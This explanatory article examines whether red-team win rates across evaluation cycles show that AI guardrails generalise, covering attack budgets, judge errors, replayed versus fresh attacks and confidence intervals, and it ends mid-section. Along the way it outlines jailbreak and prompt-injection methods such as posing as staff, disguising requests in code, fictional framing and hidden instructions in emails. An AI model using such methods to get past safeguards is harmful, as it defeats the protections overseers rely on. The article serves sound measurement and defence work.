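# Red-team win rates across evaluation cycles as a test of whether AI guardrails generalise

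## What a red-team win rate measures and what "generalise" means

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. *Red Teaming*, a short paper on measurement in this field, defines it as simulating attacks on computer systems to identify vulnerabilities and improve defences. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, use red-teaming to test their safeguards. A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop a model from giving forbidden help or taking forbidden actions. Refusal training, for example, teaches the model to decline certain requests. Other safeguards sit around the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the text going in and coming out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*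 deal with safeguards against users who try to obtain harmful information or actions.

A red team usually reports its result as a win rate, the share of its attacks that worked. Research papers call this the attack success rate. The developer may then repair the faults and see a lower rate in the next round. Whether this shows that the safeguards have improved in general, and will also stop attacks nobody has yet devised, depends on what the rate measures, and practice varies a good deal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

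### One evaluation cycle, step by step

Suppose a shoe shop runs a customer-service model. The model holds ten discount codes, for staff, students, returning customers and so on, because it has to check the codes customers type in. It must never reveal any of them. The shop hires a red team for one evaluation cycle, which is a limited round of attacks that ends with repairs.

The shop first chooses one version of the system and keeps the model, its instructions and its filters unchanged until the round ends. It includes the whole system because a fault can lie outside the safeguard being tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from a programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a model guarded by classifiers. One report looked like a complete success for the attacker, but the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, and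 an implementation error had then let up to 128 further tokens (fragments of words) reach the user.

Each code is one goal, so there are ten. The shop also decides who attacks, with what access and for how long. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that organisers settle these, among other questions, before they start. Here five attackers use the public chat window and have an attack budget of twenty attempts per code, 200 in all. The choice of goals can change the result a lot. In the Anthropic programme, attackers succeeded on the most resistant of ten questions in four reports and on the least resistant in more than thirty. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says breaking a model's safeguards takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

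The attackers then try the methods they know. Some pose as staff, some plead, and some write in another language. The mix of methods they happen to use is the cycle's attack distribution, and it affects the result even if nobody records it.

A judge decides which attempts succeeded. Even for the shop, where success means that the code appears in the reply, somebody has to decide whether seven of its eight characters count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every judge as an imperfect stand-in for the criterion that people care about. Attackers find the differences between the two. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade answers against a list of expected details, the best-scoring attackers mostly exploited the grading, for instance with answers that earned points by being very long.

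Finally the shop fixes the faults the team found, and the cycle starts again on the new version. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, call these repeated rounds "break-fix cycles". At Microsoft, where they work, the red team only finds faults, and the product teams fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that a fix can introduce new risks, so the system tested in the second cycle may differ from the first by more than the faults that were fixed.

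### Four things called a win

In the shop's first cycle, the attackers won 20 of their 200 attempts, a win rate (wins divided by attempts) of 10%. Three other figures from the same week could equally serve as measures of winning. The attackers obtained seven of the ten codes at least once, which is 70% of their goals. No single method obtained more than four codes, so they found none that worked for all ten. They obtained the first code after forty minutes.

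Repeated tries account for most of the gap between 10% and 70%. If each try at a goal independently succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1 and *k* at 20, that is about 88%; the shop's figure is lower because the wins were concentrated on a few weak codes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually count goals met rather than attacks that worked, so a researcher can raise the rate by allowing more tries. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. With fifty tries per request and a setting that makes the model's replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded on at least one try. An earlier study, which used a different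 judge, had reported 31% for a single try.

Large public competitions show the same spread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts and won over 62,000, or 3.4%. The rate was 12.7% by user session and 100% by target behaviour, because every model eventually failed on every behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which participants hid instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Its 8,648 wins are 3.2% of 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the higher figure covers only attempts they thought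 promising.

A universal jailbreak is a rarer kind of win, in which one method gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on it because a novice attempting a long and dangerous process would need reliable answers at many steps. None of the 113 reports in their programme contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine contained such answers to more than six. The count of universal jailbreaks is therefore zero or nine depending on how many questions a method must get answered, and definitions differ. Sharma and colleagues require "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. The sequel to their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), says "a majority". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues,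 2025) requires a method that gets, for any question, what unrestricted access would provide.

Time or cost to the first success is the measure closest to ordinary security thinking, in which, as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. It can show progress that a plain count of successes misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a universal jailbreak in every system tested, but also a roughly fortyfold rise in the expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse between two models released six months apart.

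Cunningham and colleagues compared two designs of classifier safeguard on several of these measures and got conflicting results. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions. The first design had 2 in 226,000 queries and the second had 5 in 569,000, practically the same rate. Paid attackers found one universal jailbreak in the first design, after 100 hours, and none in the second. Yet attackers on the second design needed less time on average to find a high-risk vulnerability. The counts are tiny, and the payment rules and questions changed between the two tests, so none of these differences is strong evidence that one design is better. But a developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could call the second design better, worse or no different.

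### Replayed attacks and fresh attacks

After the first cycle, the shop finds that nearly all the winning messages came from attackers posing as staff. It adds the winning messages to the model's training data and installs a filter for claims to be staff. At the start of the second cycle, the red team resends all 200 recorded messages, and none works. The replay rate, which is the win rate of old attacks on the current system, has fallen from 10% to zero.

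The attackers know that posing as staff no longer works, so they try a new approach. They ask the model for help with a seemingly unrelated task that involves the code, such as a translation, and win 20 of 200 new attempts. The fresh-attack rate, which covers attacks devised in the current cycle and unknown to the defenders beforehand, is 10%, the same as before the repair. The shop stopped attackers from getting codes by posing as staff, but it did not make the codes any harder to get for an attacker willing to change approach.

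Even the replay result needs care, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. An attack that works one time in five will fail a single replay four times out of five on an unchanged system. A team that replays only the attacks that worked before, once each, will therefore see a lower win rate even if the guardrails haven't improved.

Sharma and colleagues ran such a replay, sending a random tenth of the prompts from their programme to several configurations. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, about 14% against one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% against one with classifiers on both input and output. An improved set of classifiers did better still, but the researchers caution that no red teamer had targeted that version. The 16% is surprisingly low, since a model with no safety training should refuse almost nothing. The researchers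 suspect that attackers had distorted their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained much harm.

A held-out set is a collection of attacks kept apart from those used in training, and testing on one falls between replaying old attacks and mounting fresh ones. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 5,681 attempts using techniques they had not used to multiply their training examples. Some of the attempts were new designs aimed at classifiers. The success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with classifiers. This is better evidence than a replay of familiar attacks. But the set is fixed, so nobody could revise a failed attempt to work against the particular defence under test, as happens in an adaptive attack. Dziemian and colleagues similarly complain that standing security benchmarks still use out-of-date attacks on old generations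 of models. They plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios each time.

### Three claims a developer might make

After two cycles, the shop might claim that it has fixed these attacks. The list of attacks is finite, so enough replays can settle the claim.

It might say instead that attacks of these kinds now rarely succeed. To support this, the red team would write new messages of the familiar kinds, such as new ways of posing as staff, and count how many succeed. This is a statistical claim about a population the team can sample. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the observed rate estimates a success probability that exists only relative to a threat model: a criterion of success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack. Once these are specified, the estimate has a margin of error.

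The shop might also claim that attacks nobody has foreseen will fail. Only this last claim is about whether the safeguards generalise, meaning that they hold against attacks unlike those used to build and repair them. Nobody can sample attacks that haven't been devised. Let *q* be the share of future attempts that use some new kind of attack, and let *r* be the win rate for each kind. The future win rate is then (1 − *q*) × *r*(known) + *q* × *r*(new), and tests with familiar attacks measure only *r*(known). Suppose *r*(known) is 1% and the new kind works 40% of the time. If a quarter of attempts are of the new kind, the overall rate is about 11%. But attackers choose *q*, and once they learn that the new kind works, they have good reason to raise *q* towards 1.

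Developers often make commitments that cover more than the attacks their red teams have tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework with a safety level called ASL-3, Anthropic's term, which requires red-teaming to show that realistic threat actors are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous information. Those actors will choose their own methods, so the requirement includes methods the red team hasn't tried. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, and write that their red teamers represent only some of the possible adversaries and that new strategies will emerge. Cunningham and colleagues give evidence for this caution in a footnote. The paid programme found no universal jailbreak in their second design, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

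A fresh-attack rate is the closest thing to a test of generalisation, because the shop had not foreseen the second cycle's attacks when it made its first repairs. But it only shows how those repairs fared against attacks that have since appeared, and once the cycle ends, those attacks are known too. The result also depends on how inventive the attackers were. If they had spent the second cycle rewording their claims to be staff, the fresh-attack rate might well have been near zero, and the shop would have learned nothing about the translation trick.

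### Searching for flaws and measuring a rate

People use red-teaming both to find flaws and to produce a number, and the same result can be much more useful for one purpose than the other. If the shop believes that no message can extract the staff code, a single reply containing the code refutes it, however many attempts the attacker needed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues also separate red-teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark tests many models on a common dataset so that people can compare them, while their red team looks for kinds of harm that no dataset yet contains.

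A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that an absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

When a claim rests on the win rate itself, the number of attempts matters as much as the number of wins, and attackers who keep looking for new flaws can lower the rate by adding failed attempts. Suppose one of the shop's attackers finds a trick on her thirtieth attempt that works every time. If she spends the rest of a 200-attempt budget repeating it, she wins 171 times and her win rate is 85.5%. If she reports it and spends the remaining attempts looking for something different, without success, her win rate is 0.5%, even though the flaw is the same. Competition rules can encourage either behaviour. The 2025 agent contest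 encouraged repetition by basing its payments partly on the total number of successful breaks.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants moved freely between models and scenarios, and that a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. They removed identical duplicates for each model and scenario, but the count still includes reworded copies of the same trick. However, they found that wins rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, and that a model's win rate had no clear relation to how many people attacked it. These findings give some reason to take their ranking of models seriously, though the attacks were still not a random sample.

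Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn a red-team search into a measurement. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red teamer then tries to fulfil as many as possible, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent, with one curve per person. These curves distinguish a red teamer who gets lucky early from one who makes slow, steady progress, even when both might have the same win rate. They also propose that the red team keep working after release and watch for new jailbreaking methods, because the pool of adversaries grows and the pre-release curves may no longer be accurate.

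## When win rates from different cycles can be compared

A developer who has finished two cycles will want to attribute the difference in win rates to the repairs. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain what this assumes. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial. Calling the new treatment better also assumes that the percentages estimate survival among patients in general, and that three-year survival is a sensible way to judge a treatment. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, doctors would dismiss the comparison however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make this kind of comparison.

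### What the two cycles must have in common

A win rate estimates a probability defined by the success criterion, the distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack, the number of tries allowed per goal and the way the red team combines those tries into one result. A red team can't observe this probability directly, because the judge that applies the criterion can make mistakes and a list of goals stands in for the full distribution.

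Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two underlying probabilities would make sense if we knew both exactly. Measurement validity means that each observed rate accurately measures its own probability. If the shoe shop counts the codes obtained in its first cycle and the attempts won in its second, the comparison is incoherent. If it counts codes both times, but the second judge overlooks codes that the model spells out letter by letter, the comparison is coherent but the second measurement is invalid. Making more attempts reduces sampling error but fixes neither problem.

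An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), argues more bluntly that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper sets out when they can. For successive cycles, the earlier paper's position is still a good starting assumption, because so much tends to change between them, including the model, the attackers, what the attackers know and often the judge.

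Repeating the same test does not guarantee comparable win rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose contents end up in the training data for the next version of a system. The procedure is identical, but the second score no longer measures the same thing. The shop deliberately put test content into its training data when it trained its model on the winning messages and then replayed them.

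The tests do not have to be identical either. To measure toxic speech in Canada, evaluators need one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for English and French. Similarly, two cycles can use entirely different attack messages and still estimate the same quantity, as long as the shop defines that quantity by the attackers' situation, for example as what five people of a given skill can obtain in twenty attempts per code after studying the current safeguards for a week. This is the coherent way to compare fresh-attack rates, but it is hard to carry out. The second team may have read the first team's report, and published attack methods improve between cycles, so the fresh-attack rate could rise even though the safeguards are as good as before.

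Comparing win rates across cycles also requires care with the goals. According to Davies, safeguards against biological misuse take far longer to break than others, so a cycle with more biological goals will produce a lower win rate on the same model. Some goals may not be harmful at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, which included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They checked the set's ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy, which the set was meant to reflect. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly complied with it for two, while the other seven were borderline. A developer could lower its win rate on such a set by training the model to refuse harmless questions.

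### The effect of the attack budget

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a study of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack, which repeatedly samples answers under different settings, and 31% for a rival that adds a computed string of characters to the request. The rival's rate was based on one response per request. The study's own attack generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising was judged. As noted earlier, 392 tries turn a 1% chance per response into a 98% chance of at least one success. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap between them cannot show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well, using strings it had produced along the way.

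The same thing can happen between cycles. Suppose that each attempt at one of the shop's codes has a 2% chance of success in the first cycle, and that attackers make 50 attempts at each code. The repairs halve the chance to 1%. Meanwhile the shop has hired a faster team, which makes 100 attempts at each code. If attempts are independent, the formula from the previous section gives these results:

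| Cycle | Chance per attempt | Attempts per code | Chance of obtaining a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 2% | 50 | 63.6% |
| After repairs, twice the attempts | 1% | 100 | 63.4% |
| After repairs, same attempts | 1% | 50 | 39.5% |
| No repairs, half the attempts | 2% | 25 | 39.7% |

The shop has made each attack half as likely to work, but its rate per code has hardly moved. The last row is more worrying, because a shop that repaired nothing and halved its testing would report almost the same improvement as one that halved the attackers' chances and tested as much as before.

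Reporting the rate per attempt would not solve the shop's problem, because two systems with the same rate per attempt can differ in how many goals attackers eventually achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests, under each of 49 settings, from two sizes of Llama 2. The average chance of success per response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, yet the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the responses became more random. The added randomness made success less likely for many requests but raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try becomes a much larger chance of at least one success over 49 tries.

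Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance and attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred.

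Differences in difficulty between goals could explain the shortfall. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the reported ones. Other mixtures would also fit, and the shortfall might instead have arisen because later attempts resembled earlier ones and failed for the same reasons. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot use the formula to convert a rate at one budget into a rate at another. A developer who knew only the 33.6% rate at ten attempts would predict 98% at a hundred. If the next cycle allowed a hundred attempts and the win rate was 63%, the developer could credit its repairs with a large improvement when nothing about the model had changed.

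These figures also show how easily inconsistent labels can make a comparison unreliable. VentureBeat describes the same three percentages as results in coding environments, but The Decoder attributes them to a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat also gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 0% when it operates a computer with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. For the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. It also reports rates for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface with extended thinking, which were 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without additional safeguards, or 57.1% with them.

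Taken at face value, the win rates show that in one generation attacks on coding went from usually succeeding to never succeeding, while attacks through a graphical interface did the reverse. A change in the tests or the attacks would explain this at least as plausibly as two such large and opposite changes in the model. If the 63% came from a broader benchmark than coding, it also isn't directly comparable with the later coding result.

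Newer figures allow a better comparison because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 faced the same benchmark with the same attempt budgets. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate fell by a factor of roughly two and a half at each budget. For 15 attempts, the same source gives 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT 5.5, so a new version can also bring almost no change.

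These results don't extend the Opus 4.5 curve because both the budgets and the test are different. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator that cites Anthropic's system card, reports that the new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated, meaning that its attacks hardly worked on them any more. Developers have good reason to retire such a test, since they can no longer use it to distinguish a good safeguard from a better one. But the 2.0% on the new benchmark can't be compared directly with the 63.0% on an older one.

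### The choice of attack settings

Many attacks have adjustable settings, so two red teams can use the same named attack on the same goals and get very different rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this effect using 100 harmful requests and one judge throughout. They first tested an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. The attack had nine settings, which combined three templates with three conversation lengths. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the average setting on about 40%. For 88% of requests, at least one of the nine settings succeeded.

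Their second attack disguises requests in a code, and they tried it with 36 settings. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. Llama 3.1 8B resisted much better. The best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, though 43% succeeded under at least one setting. A red team that reported its best setting in one cycle and the average across settings in the next could therefore show a fall from 81% to 16% on an unchanged model.

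Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the best rate, the average and the combined coverage together. The combined figure is based on 36 tries at each request, while the best setting's figure is based on one, so some of the gap between 81% and 100% is the budget effect again. Measuring how much the variety of settings adds would require comparing the 36 settings with 36 tries at the best one.

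*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices can reverse a ranking. The study compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that wraps them in a fictional scenario, using 50 requests and Vicuna-7B, another small open model. Rewriting won 64% to 32% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each and the fictional attack had a single response. When rewriting was cut to one search and the fictional attack was given five responses, rewriting lost 16% to 66%. The change limited both attacks to five candidate responses but also gave rewriting fewer starting points, so the paper doesn't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses.

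This matters between cycles because defenders decide what to fix partly based on which attacks seem strongest. A team that had seen only the first result would work on defending against rewriting, while one that had seen only the second would work on defending against fiction.

### Errors by the judge

Even if goals, budgets and settings all match, the observed win rate includes the judge's mistakes. Call the true rate α, the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge recognises some fraction of these successes, its true positive rate or TPR. It also wrongly counts some fraction of the failures as successes, its false positive rate or FPR. Successes make up a share α of the attempts and failures make up 1 − α, so the expected observed rate is

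observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and the repairs cut the true rate from 10% to 2%. The reported rate will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% in the first cycle and 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% in the second. The true rate has fallen by a factor of five, but the reported rate has only roughly halved. Most of the 6.7% is false alarms, and the reported rate would be 5% even with a perfect safeguard.

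If the shop knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate as (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which converts the observed 6.7% back to 2%. But it has to know the error rates for each cycle. If the shop switches to a better judge with an FPR of 0.01 and nothing else changes, a true rate of 10% will appear as 9.9% instead of 13.5%, and the shop may mistake the drop for an improvement in the safeguards.

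The same judge can make different errors on different systems, because it can judge one system's answers more accurately than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, so the observed rates are 60% and 46%.

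They also point to published results by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who attacked two Claude models. A rule-based judge recorded success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT recorded 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. In a series of cycles, the two systems being compared are the model before and after repair, and repairs often change how a model writes. If the developer trains the model to explain safely why it won't help instead of giving a stock refusal, a judge that looks for stock refusals may count the new answers as wins for the attacker.

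Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a widely used program that sends ready-made attacks to a model and scores the replies. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 categories of attack, and scored each reply twice, once with Garak's built-in judges and once with a language model. Most of the built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories.

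To see which was more often right, Erez and colleagues had a second language model check the verdicts in those 22 categories. It agreed with the built-in judges 72% of the time and with the language-model judge 89% of the time. The built-in judges did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some measurements worse. These figures measure only agreement with the second model, which may itself be wrong. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with that model on 93%, which is reassuring but rests on one person's reading. Erez and colleagues estimate that reported rates can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge, far more than many of the improvements that developers announce.

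Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they ran eight attacks on three small open models. The attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%, according to a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases. It succeeded in only four, or 2.7%, according to a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the second. The researchers looked at 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

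The chance of a false alarm also grows with the attack budget, because the judge has more responses to misjudge. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, a goal that no attacker can achieve will still count as achieved 63% of the time after 100 attempts. At a 5% error rate, that rises to more than 99%. So the shop's two problems can combine, because a bigger budget in the second cycle can raise the win rate through false alarms alone.

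Nguyen and colleagues came close to this situation when they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. The refusal-phrase judge counted at least one success for every request, and the language model did so for half of them. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual check found successes for about 42% of the requests, so repeated asking did obtain real answers, but for fewer requests than the refusal-phrase judge counted. They ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance, but a difference of 93 points over 150 cases is too large to be due to sampling luck.

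A judge that is itself a language model may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, varied the randomness of attacks, targets and judges across four attack methods, five open models and two judges. An attack usually counts as a success after one harmful verdict, but when they required ten in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's randomness to zero, so it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts. This setting doesn't always remove randomness, however. Monteuuis and colleagues put 20 harmless prompts to two commercial Claude models ten times each with randomness set to zero, and one model gave exactly matching answers only 58.5% of the time.

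The study's figures need caution because two of them are reported inconsistently. Its summary says a more random judge raises the success rate by up to 54 points, but its results show one attack's rate falling by 54 points, from 86% to 32%. The fall makes more sense, since ten agreeing verdicts are harder to get from a more erratic judge. The study also gives the size of its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict can move a rate by ten points.

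Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks stayed the same even as the percentages changed, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it reversed. This is probably because Monteuuis and colleagues ran the same judges more times, whereas Nguyen and colleagues switched to judges with different criteria for success. A developer who keeps one judge, one set of goals and one budget can therefore trust the direction of a change between cycles more than its size. Even the direction is uncertain if the repairs changed the kind of answers the judge has to assess, and the developer can only find that out by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on both versions of the system.

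## What one cycle can and cannot show

A single genuine win in one cycle conclusively refutes the claim that no attack works on that version of the system.

If a red team's attempts are a fair sample of some way of attacking the system, the win rate puts limits on how often further attempts of the same sort would succeed. These limits narrow as the red team makes more attempts, so a developer with a fixed budget has some reason to spend all of it on one large cycle.

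### The case for one very large campaign

A single campaign avoids the problems of comparing cycles, because every attempt targets the same version of the system under the same rules and judge. It can also measure a win rate precisely. The 2025 agent contest recorded about 1.8 million attempts and a win rate of 3.4%. If those attempts had been independent, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.03 percentage points.

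A large campaign also picks up rare techniques. If attackers use a technique once in every 100,000 attempts, a campaign of 1.8 million attempts will almost certainly include it, while a campaign of 60 has less than a 0.1% chance.

The best statistical argument for large test campaigns comes from software testing. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) discusses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for faults. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that a campaign that finds no faults gives no degree of confidence that none exist, even if it lasts a year. Böhme instead estimates the chance that the next input will reveal anything new, as ecologists do when they estimate how many species a rainforest survey has missed. A tester who can show that this chance is below one in a hundred million has a useful guarantee, even though faults may remain.

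Böhme tested the ecologists' methods on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimates had fairly low bias and high precision, and both improved as the number of inputs grew. By analogy, if a red team attacked a model a million times and nearly all its recent wins repeated known techniques, it could reasonably conclude that attackers of the same sort had little left to discover. Sixty attempts would be too few to support that conclusion.

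### Intervals for a single win rate

Suppose the shop runs a short cycle in which six attackers make ten attempts each, and three of the 60 attempts succeed. The observed win rate is 5%. The textbook margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either side of that rate. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 60), or 2.8%, so the interval runs from −0.5% to 10.5%. This can't be right, because a win rate can't be negative.

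Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for language-model evaluations, which often have thousands of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it works poorly with few results. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, so they knew the true rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a red team fails in all 60 attempts, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, although 60 failures don't prove that attacks never succeed.

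The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It includes every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, and it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the observed rate. For 3 wins in 60, the interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. At a true rate of 13.7%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the observed 5% lies about 1.96 standard errors below it.

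The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the probabilities of the counts. It excludes any true rate that would give three or more wins less than 2.5% of the time, or three or fewer wins less than 2.5% of the time. For the shop, the interval is 1.0% to 13.9%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or a Bayesian method because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. However, their main test spread the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, whereas red teams mostly deal with low rates. A developer making a safety claim might still choose the exact interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

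With either method, the shop has learned that its true rate is probably somewhere between 2% and 14%, and so it can hardly tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose that the repair halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, and that the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the change while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent attempts needed in each cycle is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 432.

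A common refinement, which sets the false-alarm threshold using the average of the two rates, raises this to about 435. With only 60 attempts in each cycle, the shop would detect the improvement less than a fifth of the time. And 435 is enough only if the repair is the only difference between the cycles.

The shop can get a more precise comparison by using the same codes in both cycles and calculating the change for each code. Some codes are easier to obtain than others in both cycles, and comparing each code with itself removes that source of noise. In an example from Miller, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

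Repeating attempts on the same goals helps less. Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and repetition reduces only the second. If difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. To learn how well its model would protect codes in general, the shop needs more codes as well as more attempts at these ten.

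None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rescored ten attack methods with a checklist of what a harmful answer to each question would have to contain. Some of the methods had published success rates above 90%, but the best one scored about 30% on the checklist. The new score gives partial credit and the questions also changed, so the change of judge does not explain the whole difference. Still, an interval of 88% to 92% around one of the published rates would not have shown how far the score could fall under a different evaluation.

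### When every attack fails

If the six attackers win nothing, the observed rate is 0%, but a system with a true rate of 4% would also survive 60 independent attempts about 9% of the time. To find an upper limit, the shop can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

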